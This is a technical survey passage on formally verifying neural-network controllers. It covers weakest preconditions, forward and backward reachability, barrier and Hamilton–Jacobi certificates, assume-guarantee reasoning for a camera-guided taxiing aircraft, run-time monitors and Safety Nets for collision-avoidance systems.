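This step can often be done more easily without a precondition. If the situation is known exactly, one can run a network of any size and check whether its action lies in Y. The framework also allows an AI to write a plan or a small control program, so that the proof covers the plan or program instead of the AI. A precondition is worth computing when the answer must hold for many situations at once, such as when sensors are inaccurate or someone must decide in advance whether to hand over control.

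Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world, so a guarantee about the world is only as good as the model and measurements it is based on. Dickson argues that no model of the human body and society is nearly detailed enough for the threats that cause most concern, such as an engineered virus. Checking a proof also does not establish that a machine in the field matches its description, which takes physical inspection.

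The proposal makes every guarantee conditional on the world model, so the dispute is over how good such models can become. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025), by one of the proposal's co-authors, answers the critics. Defenders argue that a model can cover just one domain and allow for a range of possibilities wherever knowledge is incomplete. A wider range is less precise and makes more actions look unsafe, but the proof stays valid as long as the truth lies within the range.

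AI is already making verifiers easier to build. Vibecheck, the runner-up at VNN-COMP 2026, solved 3,108 problems without a penalty, and its two developers built it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code. That progress does not answer Dickson's main objection, which is about the world model. The defenders' reply is strongest for engineered systems such as aircraft, whose motion follows well-tested equations with measurable errors. It is much weaker for a chatbot's medical advice, because there are no comparable equations for predicting what a reader will do with it.

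## Networks that control a system over time

When a network controls a physical system, its output changes the system's state, which becomes the network's next input. A series of outputs that each look reasonable may end in a collision, and a single wrong output may do no harm. Safety is therefore a property of the closed loop, meaning the network together with the system it controls. To apply weakest preconditions to the closed loop, we compose the network with a model of the system.

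### One precondition per step

Let π be the network and p the model, which gives the next state from the current state and the control. One step of the closed loop is then the function

f(x) = p(x, π(x)).

If p is affine or a ReLU network, f is also a ReLU network, and the methods for single networks apply to it unchanged. If the equations of motion contain a sine or a product, one must first approximate these terms or enclose them between piecewise-linear bounds.

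By the composition rule, the system is in a set Y after two steps exactly when it starts in wp(f, wp(f, Y)). A safety condition usually has to hold at every step and not only at the last, so we also intersect with the safe set S each time:

S₀ = S, Sₖ₊₁ = S ∩ wp(f, Sₖ).

The set Sₖ contains exactly the states from which the system stays in S for k steps.

For example, let the state be a single number x. Left alone, the system multiplies x by 1.5 at each step, and a controller with one neuron subtracts max(0, x):

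x' = 1.5x − max(0, x), with S = [−1, 1].

For positive x the neuron is on and x' = 0.5x, so the state shrinks towards 0. For negative x the neuron is off and x' = 1.5x, so the state moves away from 0. A negative state is still in S after one step only if 1.5x ≥ −1, which gives S₁ = [−2/3, 1]. Each further step multiplies the left end by 2/3, so Sₖ = [−(2/3)ᵏ, 1]. After ten steps, the left end is about −0.017.

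### Safe for k steps and safe forever

The state −0.01 belongs to S₁₀ but leaves the safe set at the twelfth step, so a proof for k steps does not rule out a failure at step k + 1. Every negative state eventually leaves, however close to 0 it starts, so only the states in [0, 1] are safe forever.

The interval [0, 1] is an invariant set, which means that the system never leaves it once inside. A set I is invariant exactly when wp(f, I) contains I, because the next state after any state in I is then also in I. This single check therefore covers all future steps. In the example, wp(f, [0, 1]) is [0, 2], which contains [0, 1].

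Finding an invariant set is harder than checking one. If two successive sets Sₖ and Sₖ₊₁ are equal, the recursion has found the largest invariant set and can stop. In the example this never happens. The sets approach [0, 1], but none is invariant.

We can also start from a small invariant set and work outwards. From [0, 0.1], the successive preconditions are [0, 0.2], [0, 0.4], [0, 0.8] and [0, 1.6], all of which are invariant. Intersecting the last one with S gives all of [0, 1] after four steps.

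Approximation errors multiply over time because each step starts from the result of the one before. Suppose each step's inner approximation of Sₖ loses a tenth of the negative part. After ten steps, about 35 per cent of that part remains (0.9¹⁰), and all the remaining states are still safe for ten steps. If each step instead adds a tenth, the negative part grows to about 2.6 times its true length and includes unsafe states such as −0.04, which leaves the safe set at the eighth step.

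### Which direction each claim needs

Models often allow for disturbances such as gusts of wind, so one state can have many possible successors, as in Dijkstra's coin-tossing program. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes the states that must reach a target, whatever the disturbance, from those that may reach it. Dijkstra's weakest precondition is the set of states that must reach the target. A state is safe if it must stay in the safe set, meaning that no disturbance can take it into the unsafe set.

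Suppose each step of the example also adds a disturbance between −0.1 and 0.1. States from −0.6 to 1 are then certain to be in S after one step, and states from about −0.73 to 1 can be. The interval [0, 1] is no longer invariant. If the disturbance is −0.1 at every step, even a state that starts at 1 falls below −1 in seven steps. No part of S is invariant under such a disturbance, however small its limit, because a constant negative disturbance eventually makes the state negative, and the system then moves it away from 0.

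The table lists what each kind of claim requires.

| Claim | Working backwards | Working forwards |
|---|---|---|
| The system avoids an obstacle | An outer approximation of the states that may reach the obstacle, containing no starting state | An outer approximation of the future states that misses the obstacle |
| The system reaches a goal | An inner approximation of the states that must reach the goal, containing every starting state | An outer approximation of the future states that ends up inside the goal |
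| The set I is invariant | An inner approximation of the states that must lead into I, containing all of I | An outer approximation of the successors of I that lies inside I |

Forward analysis always needs outer approximations, while backward analysis needs outer approximations for obstacles and inner approximations for goals. A single starting state whose trajectory fails is enough to prove that a controller is faulty, without any approximation.

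### An encounter between two aircraft

Matoba and Fleuret proposed exact preimages as a way to decide whether an aircraft that follows a network's advisories can come too close to an intruder. Their starting point was a grid-based algorithm by Julian and Kochenderfer, which works as follows:

1. Divide the state space (two distances and an angle) into cells, and mark the cells at the edge, where an intruder first appears.
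2. For each marked cell, use a verifier to find every advisory that the network issues somewhere in the cell.
3. For each of these advisories, mark all the cells that the two aircraft could reach next.
4. Repeat until the set of marked cells stops changing, a marked cell contains a near collision, or the encounter ends.

If a cell straddles a decision boundary, the network issues one advisory in part of it and another in the rest. The algorithm must follow both advisories from the whole cell, so it marks some cells that the aircraft can never reach. Matoba and Fleuret found that, in their own small network, 5.1 per cent of cells straddle a boundary with 40 divisions per axis and 1.0 per cent with 200. These figures are lower limits because their test compares only the eight corners of each cell.

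A finer grid reduces the error but takes much more computation. The share of straddling cells falls roughly in proportion to the number of divisions, while the total number of cells grows with the cube of that number, in this case from 64,000 to 8 million. The remaining errors also accumulate. If each step enlarged the set of reachable states by 1 per cent, the set would be almost half as large again after the 40 or so steps of an encounter.

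Matoba and Fleuret's algorithm has no grid. It computes the preimage Ξᵢ of each of the five advisories once, at the start. If Rₜ is the set of states that can occur after t steps, then

Rₜ = Ψ(1, Ξ₁ ∩ Rₜ₋₁) ∪ … ∪ Ψ(5, Ξ₅ ∩ Rₜ₋₁),

where Ψ(i, R) contains every state that can follow from a state in R under advisory i. The analysis moves forwards in time, and only the network runs backwards. With approximate preimages, each Ξᵢ would have to be an outer approximation, since an inner one could omit states that really occur.

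Five preimages replace up to five verifier calls per cell, or up to 40 million calls on the finest grid. Matoba and Fleuret expected a preimage to take about as much computation as one verifier call, but they did not prove this. They published maps of the advisories but no result from a complete encounter analysis.

Exact decision sets remove only the uncertainty about which advisory the network gives. The function Ψ still has to cover random variation in the motion and every manoeuvre that the model allows the intruder aircraft. For some realistic settings, Julian and Kochenderfer could not rule out near collisions. If the cause is an intruder that turns the wrong way at every step, exact decision sets will not change that result.

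Closed-loop analysis can also prove that a system is unsafe. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) worked backwards from collisions in a version of the closed loop that rounds the state to a grid. When they could not prove safety, they made the rounding finer until they found collisions that also occur without rounding. Most earlier work on these networks had checked individual advisories, which does not establish whether the aircraft collide.

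### Backwards from an obstacle

Rober, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, compute outer approximations of the states that lead to an obstacle without passing any set backwards through the network. For a system with linear equations of motion, each step back in time works like this:

1. Ignore the network and find a box that contains every state from which some permitted control leads to the target.
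2. Compute linear bounds on the network's output over this box.
3. For each state variable, solve two linear programs to find its smallest and largest value among the states from which a control within these bounds leads to the target. The results form a smaller box, which becomes the next target.

If each linear program covers only one step, the corners that each box adds become part of the next target, and the error grows. Including the conditions for all later steps in the same program reduces this growth. In a test with a double integrator, the last box from the one-step method had 25.5 times the area of the tightest possible box. Including the later conditions and using some splitting reduced the factor to 5.7, with about the same running time.

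Backward analysis can prove safety in some cases where forward analysis cannot. Rober and colleagues trained a network to steer a robot around an obstacle, above it from some starting points and below it from others. Their forward method described the robot's possible positions at each step by a single convex set. To contain both groups of paths, this set also had to contain the obstacle between them, so the method could not prove the robot safe. The backward sets stayed close to the obstacle and never touched the starting area, which proved the robot safe after 2 seconds of computation.

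In a second version of the robot, the network outputs a heading between 0 and 2π, where both ends of the range mean "drive right". The backward sets revealed a fault in this design. The network should output almost 0 just above the horizontal axis and almost 2π just below it. A ReLU network is continuous, so it must output π somewhere in between, which means "drive left". A robot to the right of the obstacle would therefore drive straight into it. The robot was still safe because it started on the left. With headings from −π to π, the fault would have been on the left as well, and the starting area would have been unsafe.

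The largest test was a quadrotor with six state variables and a controller with two layers of 20 neurons. An earlier version of the method took 3,796 seconds, and the new one took 28, mainly because it splits the region only where the bounds are loose. The first backward box lay entirely inside the obstacle set, so every state that leads into the set was already in it. One backward step therefore proved that no trajectory within the assumed operating region can ever enter the set from outside. However, the obstacle set includes only states in which every velocity component is between −1 and 1, so the proof does not rule out flying through the obstacle at a higher speed.

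### FaBRIC: meeting in the middle

FaBRIC, a method Akinwande and colleagues published in March 2026, splits the time horizon between forward and backward analysis. It computes outer approximations of the future states for the first F steps and works back from the target for the remaining B steps.

- To prove that the system reaches a goal, FaBRIC checks that the forward set at step F lies inside an inner approximation of the states that must reach the goal in B steps.
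- To prove that it avoids an obstacle, FaBRIC checks that none of the forward sets touches the obstacle, and that the last one also misses an outer approximation of the states that may reach the obstacle within B steps.

The outer approximations come from a procedure like the one by Rober and colleagues, extended to nonlinear equations of motion. The tool finds a box, recomputes all bounds on that box alone, and repeats this until the box stops shrinking. INVPROP uses output conditions to tighten its bounds in a similar way. After five backward steps, the boxes for a model of a car were more than 40 times smaller than those from the older method. For an aircraft with six state variables, they were more than 2,900 times smaller. The older method often ran out of time, which explains part of this gap.

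FaBRIC computes inner approximations by guessing and checking. It samples points in the outer approximation and keeps those that forward analysis proves will reach the goal. It then fits a large box inside the convex hull of these points and uses forward analysis again to prove that the whole box reaches the goal. BURNS, the only earlier tool for such systems, found no usable set for the car or the aircraft.

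The table compares FaBRIC with forward analysis alone for the largest controller of each system. The time for forward analysis covers both properties because one run proves them together.

| System | Steps forward + backward | Forward only (s) | FaBRIC, avoid (s) | FaBRIC, reach (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart | 15 + 5 | 3.3 | 8.9 | 16.7 |
| Car | 47 + 3 | 2,928 | 409 | 385 |
| Aircraft | 8 + 2 | 7,223 | 4,182 | 10,659 |

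For the car, FaBRIC is more than seven times as fast as forward analysis on each property and 3.7 times as fast on the two together. For the aircraft, it is faster only at proving avoidance, and proving both properties takes about twice as long. For the cart, the backward steps add time without any benefit. The user chooses how to divide the steps, and Akinwande and colleagues left finding the best division to future work.

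### Growing a region of attraction

FaBRIC's proofs end after a fixed number of steps. For claims about all time, Vincent and Schwager use the linear regions that their marching algorithm lists. They look for regions of attraction, sets of states from which the system converges to a fixed point, where it stays. The procedure starts from a small set and works outwards:

1. In each linear region the closed loop is an affine map, x' = Cx + d. Solve x = Cx + d to find its fixed point, and check that the point lies inside the region.
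2. Check that all eigenvalues of C have a magnitude below 1, which means that nearby states converge to the fixed point.
3. Find a small invariant polytope around the point, inside the region.
4. Compute the preimage of this polytope, then the preimage of the result, and so on.

Every set in this sequence is both invariant and a region of attraction, so the user can stop the computation at any step and have a valid answer. A recursion that instead shrinks the safe set from outside proves that the system stays safe for all time only once the set stops changing.

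The number of regions grows quickly when T steps are treated as one network with T copies of the closed loop. A learned model of the van der Pol oscillator, a standard test system with two state variables, has 248 regions for one step and 33,946 for ten. Vincent and Schwager found that this network is a homeomorphism, a continuous function with a continuous inverse. The preimage of a connected set is therefore connected, so the algorithm can start inside the preimage and search only there. It visited only 2,735 regions, and the time fell from 16 minutes to 1.

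Listing all 93,298 regions of the taxiing aircraft model took 44 hours. The model has two stable fixed points, whose regions of attraction consisted of 13,805 polytopes after 51 backward steps. The result proves that the modelled aircraft settles at one of these points, but does not by itself show that either point is on the centreline.

Vincent and Schwager also computed a control invariant set for a pendulum. From each state in such a set, at least one permitted control keeps the system inside, so the set describes what some controller could achieve rather than what a particular controller does. In this case they started with the domain and shrank it inward. The recursion stopped after 61 steps and 10 hours, leaving a set of three separate pieces made up of 958 polytopes.

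### Control envelopes and barrier certificates

If an invariant set is known, proving that a system stays safe forever requires checking only one step. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug-delivery controller, describes VerSAILLE, a method that starts from a control envelope, a rule for which controls are acceptable in each state. Engineers first use a proof assistant to show that any controller that obeys the envelope keeps the system safe forever. A verifier then only has to show that the network obeys the envelope. VerSAILLE's developers demonstrated the method on airborne collision avoidance.

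In the one-dimensional example, the system is x' = 1.5x + u, where u is the control. To keep the state in [0, 1], u must lie between −1.5x and 1 − 1.5x. The controller's output, −max(0, x), satisfies this condition for every x from 0 to 1, so a state that starts in the interval stays there.

If no invariant set is known, one can train a second network to describe one. A barrier certificate is a function h that is at least 0 on all starting states and negative on all unsafe states, and for which the set where h ≥ 0 is invariant. This set is the weakest precondition of "output at least 0" for the certificate network. The function

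h(x) = x − max(0, 2x − 1)

is a certificate for the example with starting states in [0, 1]. It equals x up to 0.5 and 1 − x after that, so it is at least 0 exactly on [0, 1].

Training does not guarantee that a network satisfies these conditions. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* gives an exact test for systems that move in continuous time, where a formula g(x) gives the velocity at each state x. A trajectory can leave the set only through its boundary, where h = 0, so the test needs only the linear regions that contain part of this boundary. In each of these regions, h is affine with gradient w, so it changes at the rate w·g(x) along a trajectory. The set is invariant exactly when w·g(x) ≥ 0 at every boundary point in every such region.

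A continuous-time version of the example has velocity g(x) = 0.5x − max(0, x). At x = 0, the slope of h is 1 and the velocity is 0, so their product is 0. At x = 1, the slope is −1 and the velocity is −0.5, so the product is 0.5. Neither product is negative, so the set is invariant.

The algorithm finds one region on the boundary and then moves to its neighbours. In the paper's experiments, it proved 17 of the 24 certificates correct and the other 7 wrong, while the earlier method proved only 5 correct and could not refute any. A certificate with two layers of 64 neurons took 216 seconds for a system with two state variables, but one with two layers of only 12 neurons took more than eight hours for a system with six.

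*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) uses monotone networks and a training loss that is 0 exactly when the barrier conditions hold, so reaching a loss of 0 is enough to prove them. Ladner and colleagues describe a related set of VNN-COMP 2026 problems about Lyapunov functions, which prove that a system settles by decreasing along every trajectory. The controlled system is a quadrotor, and a small ReLU network replaces its equations of motion so that an ordinary verifier can handle the whole control loop.

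### Hamilton–Jacobi certificates

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability assigns each state a value, the worst violation of the safety condition along the trajectory that starts there. A value of at most 0 means the system stays safe forever. If we measure the violation in the example as |x| − 1, the value is x − 1 for every x ≥ 0, since the state only shrinks from there, and infinite for every x < 0. The states with a value of at most 0 are again [0, 1].

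Traditional methods compute the value on a grid, which becomes infeasible with many state variables. Neural methods instead train a network to approximate it. Errors that make unsafe states look safe are worse than errors that rule out safe states, so *ConDR* (2026) trains the network to err on the side of caution, aiming for an outer approximation of the unsafe set. *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) proves a bound on how far the network violates the equation that defines the value, and derives both inner and outer approximations from that bound. For example, if the learned value is guaranteed to be within 0.1 of the true value, states with a learned value of at most −0.1 are safe and those above 0.1 are unsafe.

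A certificate does not have to match the true value. Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026), in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, require only two properties of a network V:

- If V(x) ≤ 0, then x satisfies the safety condition.
- If V(x) ≤ 0, then V(f(x)) ≤ 0.

The set where V ≤ 0 is invariant by the second property and contains only safe states by the first, so it is an inner approximation of the states from which the system stays safe forever.

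Approximate preimages help with the training. The states that violate either property form a preimage, which Clement and colleagues approximate with boxes from a random forest, as RF-ProVe does. They draw states from these boxes, test each one exactly and retrain the network on those that violate a property. The earlier method instead follows gradients to search for violations one at a time. The boxes may include states that satisfy both properties or miss some that don't, but this doesn't affect soundness because an exact verifier checks the finished certificate.

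| System | State variables | Certified share, earlier method | Certified share, with boxes | Time, earlier method (s) | Time, with boxes (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 96.9% | 97.4% | 219 | 108 |
| Unicycle | 3 | 94.3% | 94.6% | 5,793 | 1,287 |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 45.9% | 45.0% | 8,326 | 1,970 |
| Model racing car | 4 | none | 61.6% | over 9,000 | 1,729 |
| Robot arm | 6 | 49.0% | 69.9% | 7,955 | 1,732 |

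The certified share is the fraction of truly safe states that the certificate covers, averaged over three training runs. Clement and colleagues counted a state as truly safe if a simulation from it stayed safe for 100 steps, as a substitute for staying safe forever. The method did not increase coverage on the cart and pole, whose unsafe region has curved boundaries that boxes fit badly.

The certificate can also serve as a shield during operation. Before each step, the shield predicts the next state under the main controller's command. If V is at most 0 at that state, the system executes the command. Otherwise, a backup controller takes over. A system that starts in a certified state then stays safe forever, provided that the model used in the proof matches the real system.

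In five simulated runs of the racing car with a steering delay and other disturbances, the main controller hit an obstacle every time and the shielded car never did. The backup controller on its own crashed in four of the five runs, although the proof rules out a crash from any certified state. Those four runs must have started outside the certified set or departed from the verified model. The shield also brakes when the predicted state falls outside the certified set. The proof does not cover this braking, so it cannot alone explain why the shielded car never crashed.

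## From a network guarantee to a system guarantee

The proof for the racing-car shield holds only if the model matches the car, and nothing in the certificate can establish that. Every argument from a network's precondition to the safety of a whole system has similar gaps to fill. Written out in full, it has four premises:

- Every input that reaches the network in operation lies in the precondition.
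- For every input in the precondition, the network's output satisfies the postcondition.
- As long as the outputs satisfy the postcondition, the model of the whole system stays safe.
- The real system behaves as the model describes.

Computing a precondition proves only that the inputs that satisfy it lead to acceptable outputs. A closed-loop analysis can prove that these outputs keep the modeled system safe. Claims about real inputs and about how well the model matches reality need measurements as evidence, because they concern the physical world.

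The choice of postcondition also matters. The weakest precondition of "turn left" describes all the inputs for which the network outputs "turn left", but a separate specification is needed to judge whether turning left is correct for those inputs.

### Assume-guarantee reasoning

Assume-guarantee reasoning proves a property P of a system from separate proofs about its parts. A system with two parts, M₁ and M₂, satisfies P if M₂ satisfies an assumption A and M₁ satisfies P whenever its surroundings satisfy A.

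*Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018) applies this rule to an emergency brake. M₂ is a network that classifies camera images of traffic lights, and M₁ consists of the brake and the vehicle. The property to prove is that the vehicle stops within three seconds of a red light. An ordinary model checker can prove that M₁ stops in time whenever the network outputs "red". The remaining step is to show that the network outputs "red" whenever the light is red.

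For that step, they propose to group similar training images with the same label and use Reluplex to prove that the network gives this label to every point within a certain distance of a group's centre. The regions proved for "red" together form an inner approximation of the precondition of "red". On an ACAS Xu network, they proved 125 regions free of any wrong advisory and another 52 free of particular wrong advisories. One region contains all inputs whose five normalised values differ from those of a central point by at most 0.28 in total. If each normalised input has a range of length 1, this region fills at most 0.05 per cent of the domain.

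The braking proof fails if a red light produces an image outside the proved regions. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore call their evidence conditional and propose run-time guards that detect such inputs and trigger a fail-safe action.

### Removing the vision network

In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) start with the system rather than the network. They remove the network and compute what the rest of the system needs from it. Their case study is an experimental system that keeps an aircraft near the centreline of a taxiway. Its 24-layer network, TaxiNet, uses a camera picture to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its angle to it. A controller steers by these estimates. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centreline and turn no more than 35 degrees away from it.

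The coarsest version of the model has three positions (left, centre, right), three headings (left, straight, right) and three commands (turn left, go straight, turn right). The method works as follows:

1. Check that the controller and the aircraft model are safe if every estimate is correct. This exposes faults that have nothing to do with vision.
2. Remove the camera and the network, and allow the estimates to take any value at any time.
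3. Add an error state for leaving the taxiway or turning too far, and mark every state from which the model can reach it before the next estimate arrives.
4. For each sequence of estimates, collect all the states that the model might then be in. If any of them is an error state, forbid the sequence.
5. The sequences that remain form the weakest assumption on the estimates.

Every vision system that satisfies this assumption keeps the modelled aircraft safe, regardless of the network's size or the weather. No other condition on the estimates alone guarantees safety while ruling out fewer sequences.

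Each command corresponds to three of the nine possible estimates, so we can write the assumption as a list of permitted commands:

| Position and heading | Permitted commands |
|---|---|
| Centre, straight | All three |
| Right, heading right | Turn left |
| Right, straight | Turn left, go straight |
| Centre, heading left | Turn right, go straight |

The three remaining states mirror the last three rows. When the aircraft is on the right and heading right, the correct estimate leads to a left turn, and so do the wrong estimates "centre, heading right" and "right, straight". The assumption permits these two errors because they don't change the turn.

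The assumption has seven states, while the model of the controller and aircraft has 99. With 101 positions instead of three, the assumption has 301 states and takes 82 seconds to compute.

### The assumption as a monitor

A run-time monitor can check each of TaxiNet's estimates against the assumption and stop the aircraft as soon as one violates it. Păsăreanu and colleagues used PRISM, a tool that computes probabilities in such models, to confirm that the monitored system never violates either safety limit. They also measured TaxiNet's error rates on 11,108 images to find out how often the monitor would stop the aircraft. For both versions of the network they tried, the probability of a stop approached 1 as the aircraft taxied longer, although it rose more slowly for the more accurate version.

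The error rates in the paper's appendix show how this happens. When the aircraft is at the centre and heading straight, the network's estimates cause an unnecessary right turn 29 per cent of the time. The aircraft is then on the right and heading right, where 26 per cent of the estimates are forbidden. If left turns are included, the monitor stops the aircraft within two estimates about 8 per cent of the time. Each of these stops is justified in the model, because the next command would have broken a safety limit. The monitor therefore keeps the system safe, but it stops the aircraft too often for the system to be of much use.

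The monitor also depends heavily on the model, because it never observes the aircraft's position. It starts from a known position and calculates each later position from the commands, so its seven states are the seven combinations of position and heading that the modelled aircraft can reach. Suppose the aircraft skids from the centre to the right on a wet surface, still heading straight. The monitor continues as if the aircraft were at the centre, where every command is permitted. If the network then makes a mistake that causes a right turn, the monitor allows it and the aircraft leaves the taxiway.

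If the model includes skids, the assumption has to forbid every estimate that would be unsafe for even one possible position, so it may permit no estimates.

### Assumptions on outputs and preconditions on inputs

The weakest assumption is a condition on the network's outputs over time, while a weakest precondition is a set of inputs. They answer different questions, but they fit together. From a version of the assumption that also mentions the aircraft's real state, Păsăreanu and colleagues extract a separate requirement for each state s, namely a set Yₛ of estimates that are safe there. Let C(s) be the set of images that the camera can take in state s, and let f be the network. The network meets all the requirements if

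C(s) lies inside wp(f, Yₛ) for every state s.

The controller and the aircraft model determine Yₛ, and the network determines wp(f, Yₛ). C(s) depends instead on the camera, the scenery and the weather.

These requirements are stricter than the assumption they come from, but easier to test, because a single image labelled with the aircraft's real position is enough. They are also more lenient than requiring correct estimates, because they allow harmless errors.

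### From pixels to scenes

A colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels consists of 1.8 million values from 0 to 255, so the number of possible images has more than four million digits. Almost all of these images look like noise. An inner approximation could therefore contain nearly all possible images but no photographs of a road.

Limits on how much each pixel may change do not describe a set of scenes either. If a car moves a few centimetres, the scene is almost the same, but pixels along the edges of objects can switch from dark to bright, which puts the new photograph outside a box of small pixel changes. Most points inside the box are the original photograph with faint noise added.

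One way to describe the images of real scenes is to model the camera as a function from the vehicle's position to the pixels. Combining this function with the network gives a function with only a few inputs. Păsăreanu and colleagues cite two such methods. The one for aircraft landing does not scale to large networks, and the one for road vehicles covers only a single three-dimensional scene and one camera model. A guarantee from such a method applies only if the real scene, light and lens match the model.

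Another way is to train a generative model, a second network g that produces an image from the state s and a few extra numbers z, which stand for variations such as lighting. The combined network f(g(s, z)) has few inputs, so we can compute which values of s and z lead to acceptable estimates. The result covers only images that g can produce. If the training images included no wet taxiways, g may never produce one, and the proof then excludes them with no indication that they are missing.

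### Error rates in place of a camera model

In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) avoid modelling the camera by replacing it and TaxiNet with a table of measured probabilities. The table gives the probability of each estimate in each real state. Together with the controller and the aircraft model, it forms a Markov chain, a system whose next state depends only on the current state and chance.

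The measurements have to come from the conditions in which the aircraft will operate. TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91 per cent of bright images but only 54 per cent of dark ones. Watson and colleagues therefore made a separate table for each kind of light and analysed runs of 40 steps, with one kind of light in each half. The aircraft had at least a 90 per cent chance of starting on the centreline and heading straight.

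| Light in the first and second half | Worst-case probability of straying too far |
|---|---|
| Bright, bright | 3% |
| Bright, dark | 32% |
| Dark, bright | 37% |
| Dark, dark | 55% |
| One table for all images | 31% |

A single table for all images would overstate the aircraft's danger tenfold in bright light and greatly understate it in the dark. A simulated race car's worst-case error probability similarly depended on the track. It was 7 per cent over four right turns and 34 per cent over four left turns, so a designer might allow the car only on clockwise circuits.

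The method also produces weakest preconditions, but these are sets of probability distributions over starting states. Let b list the probability of an error from each starting state, and let x list the probabilities of starting in those states. The overall error probability is the weighted sum x·b, so the condition "error probability at most ε" is the linear inequality x·b ≤ ε. The distributions that satisfy it form the weakest precondition, which is again a polytope.

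One example in the paper has two starting states, with error probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1. To keep the overall error probability at or below 0.15, the system must start in the riskier state at most half the time. The paper incorrectly states that the 0.15 limit holds as long as neither state has a starting probability above 0.7. If the system starts in the riskier state with probability 0.7, the overall error probability is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.17.

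Another rule covers long operations in which the order of conditions is unknown. Suppose every phase, bright or dark, has an error probability of at most ε from any permitted starting distribution, and ends in a permitted distribution if no error occurs. Then the error probability over k phases is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. With ε = 0.17 and five phases, this limit is 61 per cent.

These results apply to networks of any size, but they depend on representative data. The tables for bright and dark conditions don't cover fog. The Markov chain also draws each estimate independently given the real state, whereas dirt on the lens could cause the same mistake at every step. Such repeated mistakes can take the aircraft off course much sooner than occasional ones.

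*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) also argues for statistical certification, on the grounds that formal verification is intractable for networks with more than a few thousand neurons. That claim is too broad, since α,β-CROWN has proved properties of VGG-16 for small changes to particular images. But the argument for statistical evidence is much stronger when a claim covers all the images a camera might take.

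Păsăreanu's and Watson's methods both require a short description of the system's state, such as its distance from a centreline. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) points out that many newer systems have no such description and work directly on embeddings, the lists of numbers into which networks convert images. The paper proposes stating and monitoring requirements in terms of these embeddings. Such a monitor can detect a danger only if the embedding reflects it.

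### Monitors that reject inputs

If nobody can prove that all real inputs lie in the precondition, a monitor can check each input as it arrives. Liu and colleagues suggest using the boxes from PreBoxes for this check in a Simplex architecture, where a simple, trusted controller takes over from a complex one when a monitor raises an alarm. The network then handles only inputs for which its output has been proved acceptable.

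A proof about the network applies to the sensor readings the network receives, so even when the proof holds, sensor error can make the output wrong for the true situation. Suppose a car must brake whenever an obstacle is less than 30 metres away, and its distance sensor can be wrong by up to 2 metres. Proving that the network brakes at every reading below 31 metres is not enough, because an obstacle at 29.5 metres can produce a reading of 31.5. The precondition must contain every reading that a dangerous distance can produce, so it has to extend to 32 metres.

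Sometimes the monitor must instead check that every state compatible with the reading lies inside an approved box, so it accepts fewer readings. If each input's error can be up to 2 per cent of the box's width in either direction, the accepted readings fill 82 per cent of a box with five inputs (0.96⁵), but less than 2 per cent of a box with 100 inputs.

Every good input outside the inner approximation causes a false alarm. On ACAS Xu, PreBoxes covered at most 47 per cent of the exact set, so a monitor based on its boxes would reject more than half of the good inputs if all inputs were equally likely. The fallback would then control the system most of the time, and the system would hardly benefit from the network.

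The fallback must be safe in every state in which an alarm can occur, even allowing for the time it takes to switch over. Stopping can be the fallback for a taxiing aircraft but not for one in flight. If the fallback relies on the same camera as the network, a dirty lens can disable both.

### Safety Nets

For networks that replace a lookup table, part of the table can serve as the fallback. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, built such systems for HCAS and VCAS, two open-source collision-avoidance systems modelled on early prototypes of ACAS X. They ran each network on every grid point of its table and stored the points where it gave the wrong advisory. The system first looks for the current state among the stored points and uses the network only if it finds no match.

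| System | Networks | Grid points | Share the networks get right | Size of complete system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAS | 40 | 2.2 million | 99.65% | 5 megabytes |
| VCAS | 9 | 36 million | 97.77% | 234 megabytes |

The complete system agrees with the table at every grid point, no matter how poor the networks are, because a worse network only makes the list of exceptions longer. No verifier is needed, since the number of grid points is finite.

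Real aircraft states seldom fall exactly on a grid point, so the system rounds each one to the nearest point. If neighbouring points stood for distances of 1,000 and 2,000 feet, it would treat an intruder at 1,499 feet as if it were at 1,000 feet. The original system interpolates between the table's scores instead, so the two systems can give different advisories between grid points.

Christensen and colleagues describe an earlier version that covers the space between the points. It divides a reduced input space into 304,000 boxes and uses verifiers to check each. The network handles the boxes in which every advisory it can output is consistent with the table, and the table handles the others. The boxes that pass form an inner approximation of the inputs on which the network agrees with the table.

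The reported memory savings are relative to the table of a fuller ACAS X system, which takes at least 4 gigabytes. With rounding, a plain list of advisories for the same grid points needs only one byte per point, or about 2 megabytes for HCAS and 36 for VCAS, which is less than either Safety Net. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format would reduce the VCAS system to about 21 megabytes. They show that the method can guarantee agreement with a table, but they have not yet shown that it saves memory on a full-sized system.

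Agreement with the table also does not prove that the aircraft will avoid a collision. The table's own advisories need a closed-loop analysis, and its assumptions about how aircraft move need evidence from real flights.

### Coverage by volume and coverage of real cases

The 99.65 per cent for HCAS is a share of grid points, and coverage figures for preconditions are shares of volume, so neither measures the share of real cases.

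Suppose a network has five inputs, every point in the domain is good, and an inner approximation covers 95 per cent of the domain's volume. If each input stays within one half of its range in real operation, all real cases lie in a region with (1/2)⁵, or about 3.1 per cent, of the volume. The uncovered 5 per cent may contain this whole region, in which case the approximation misses every real case.

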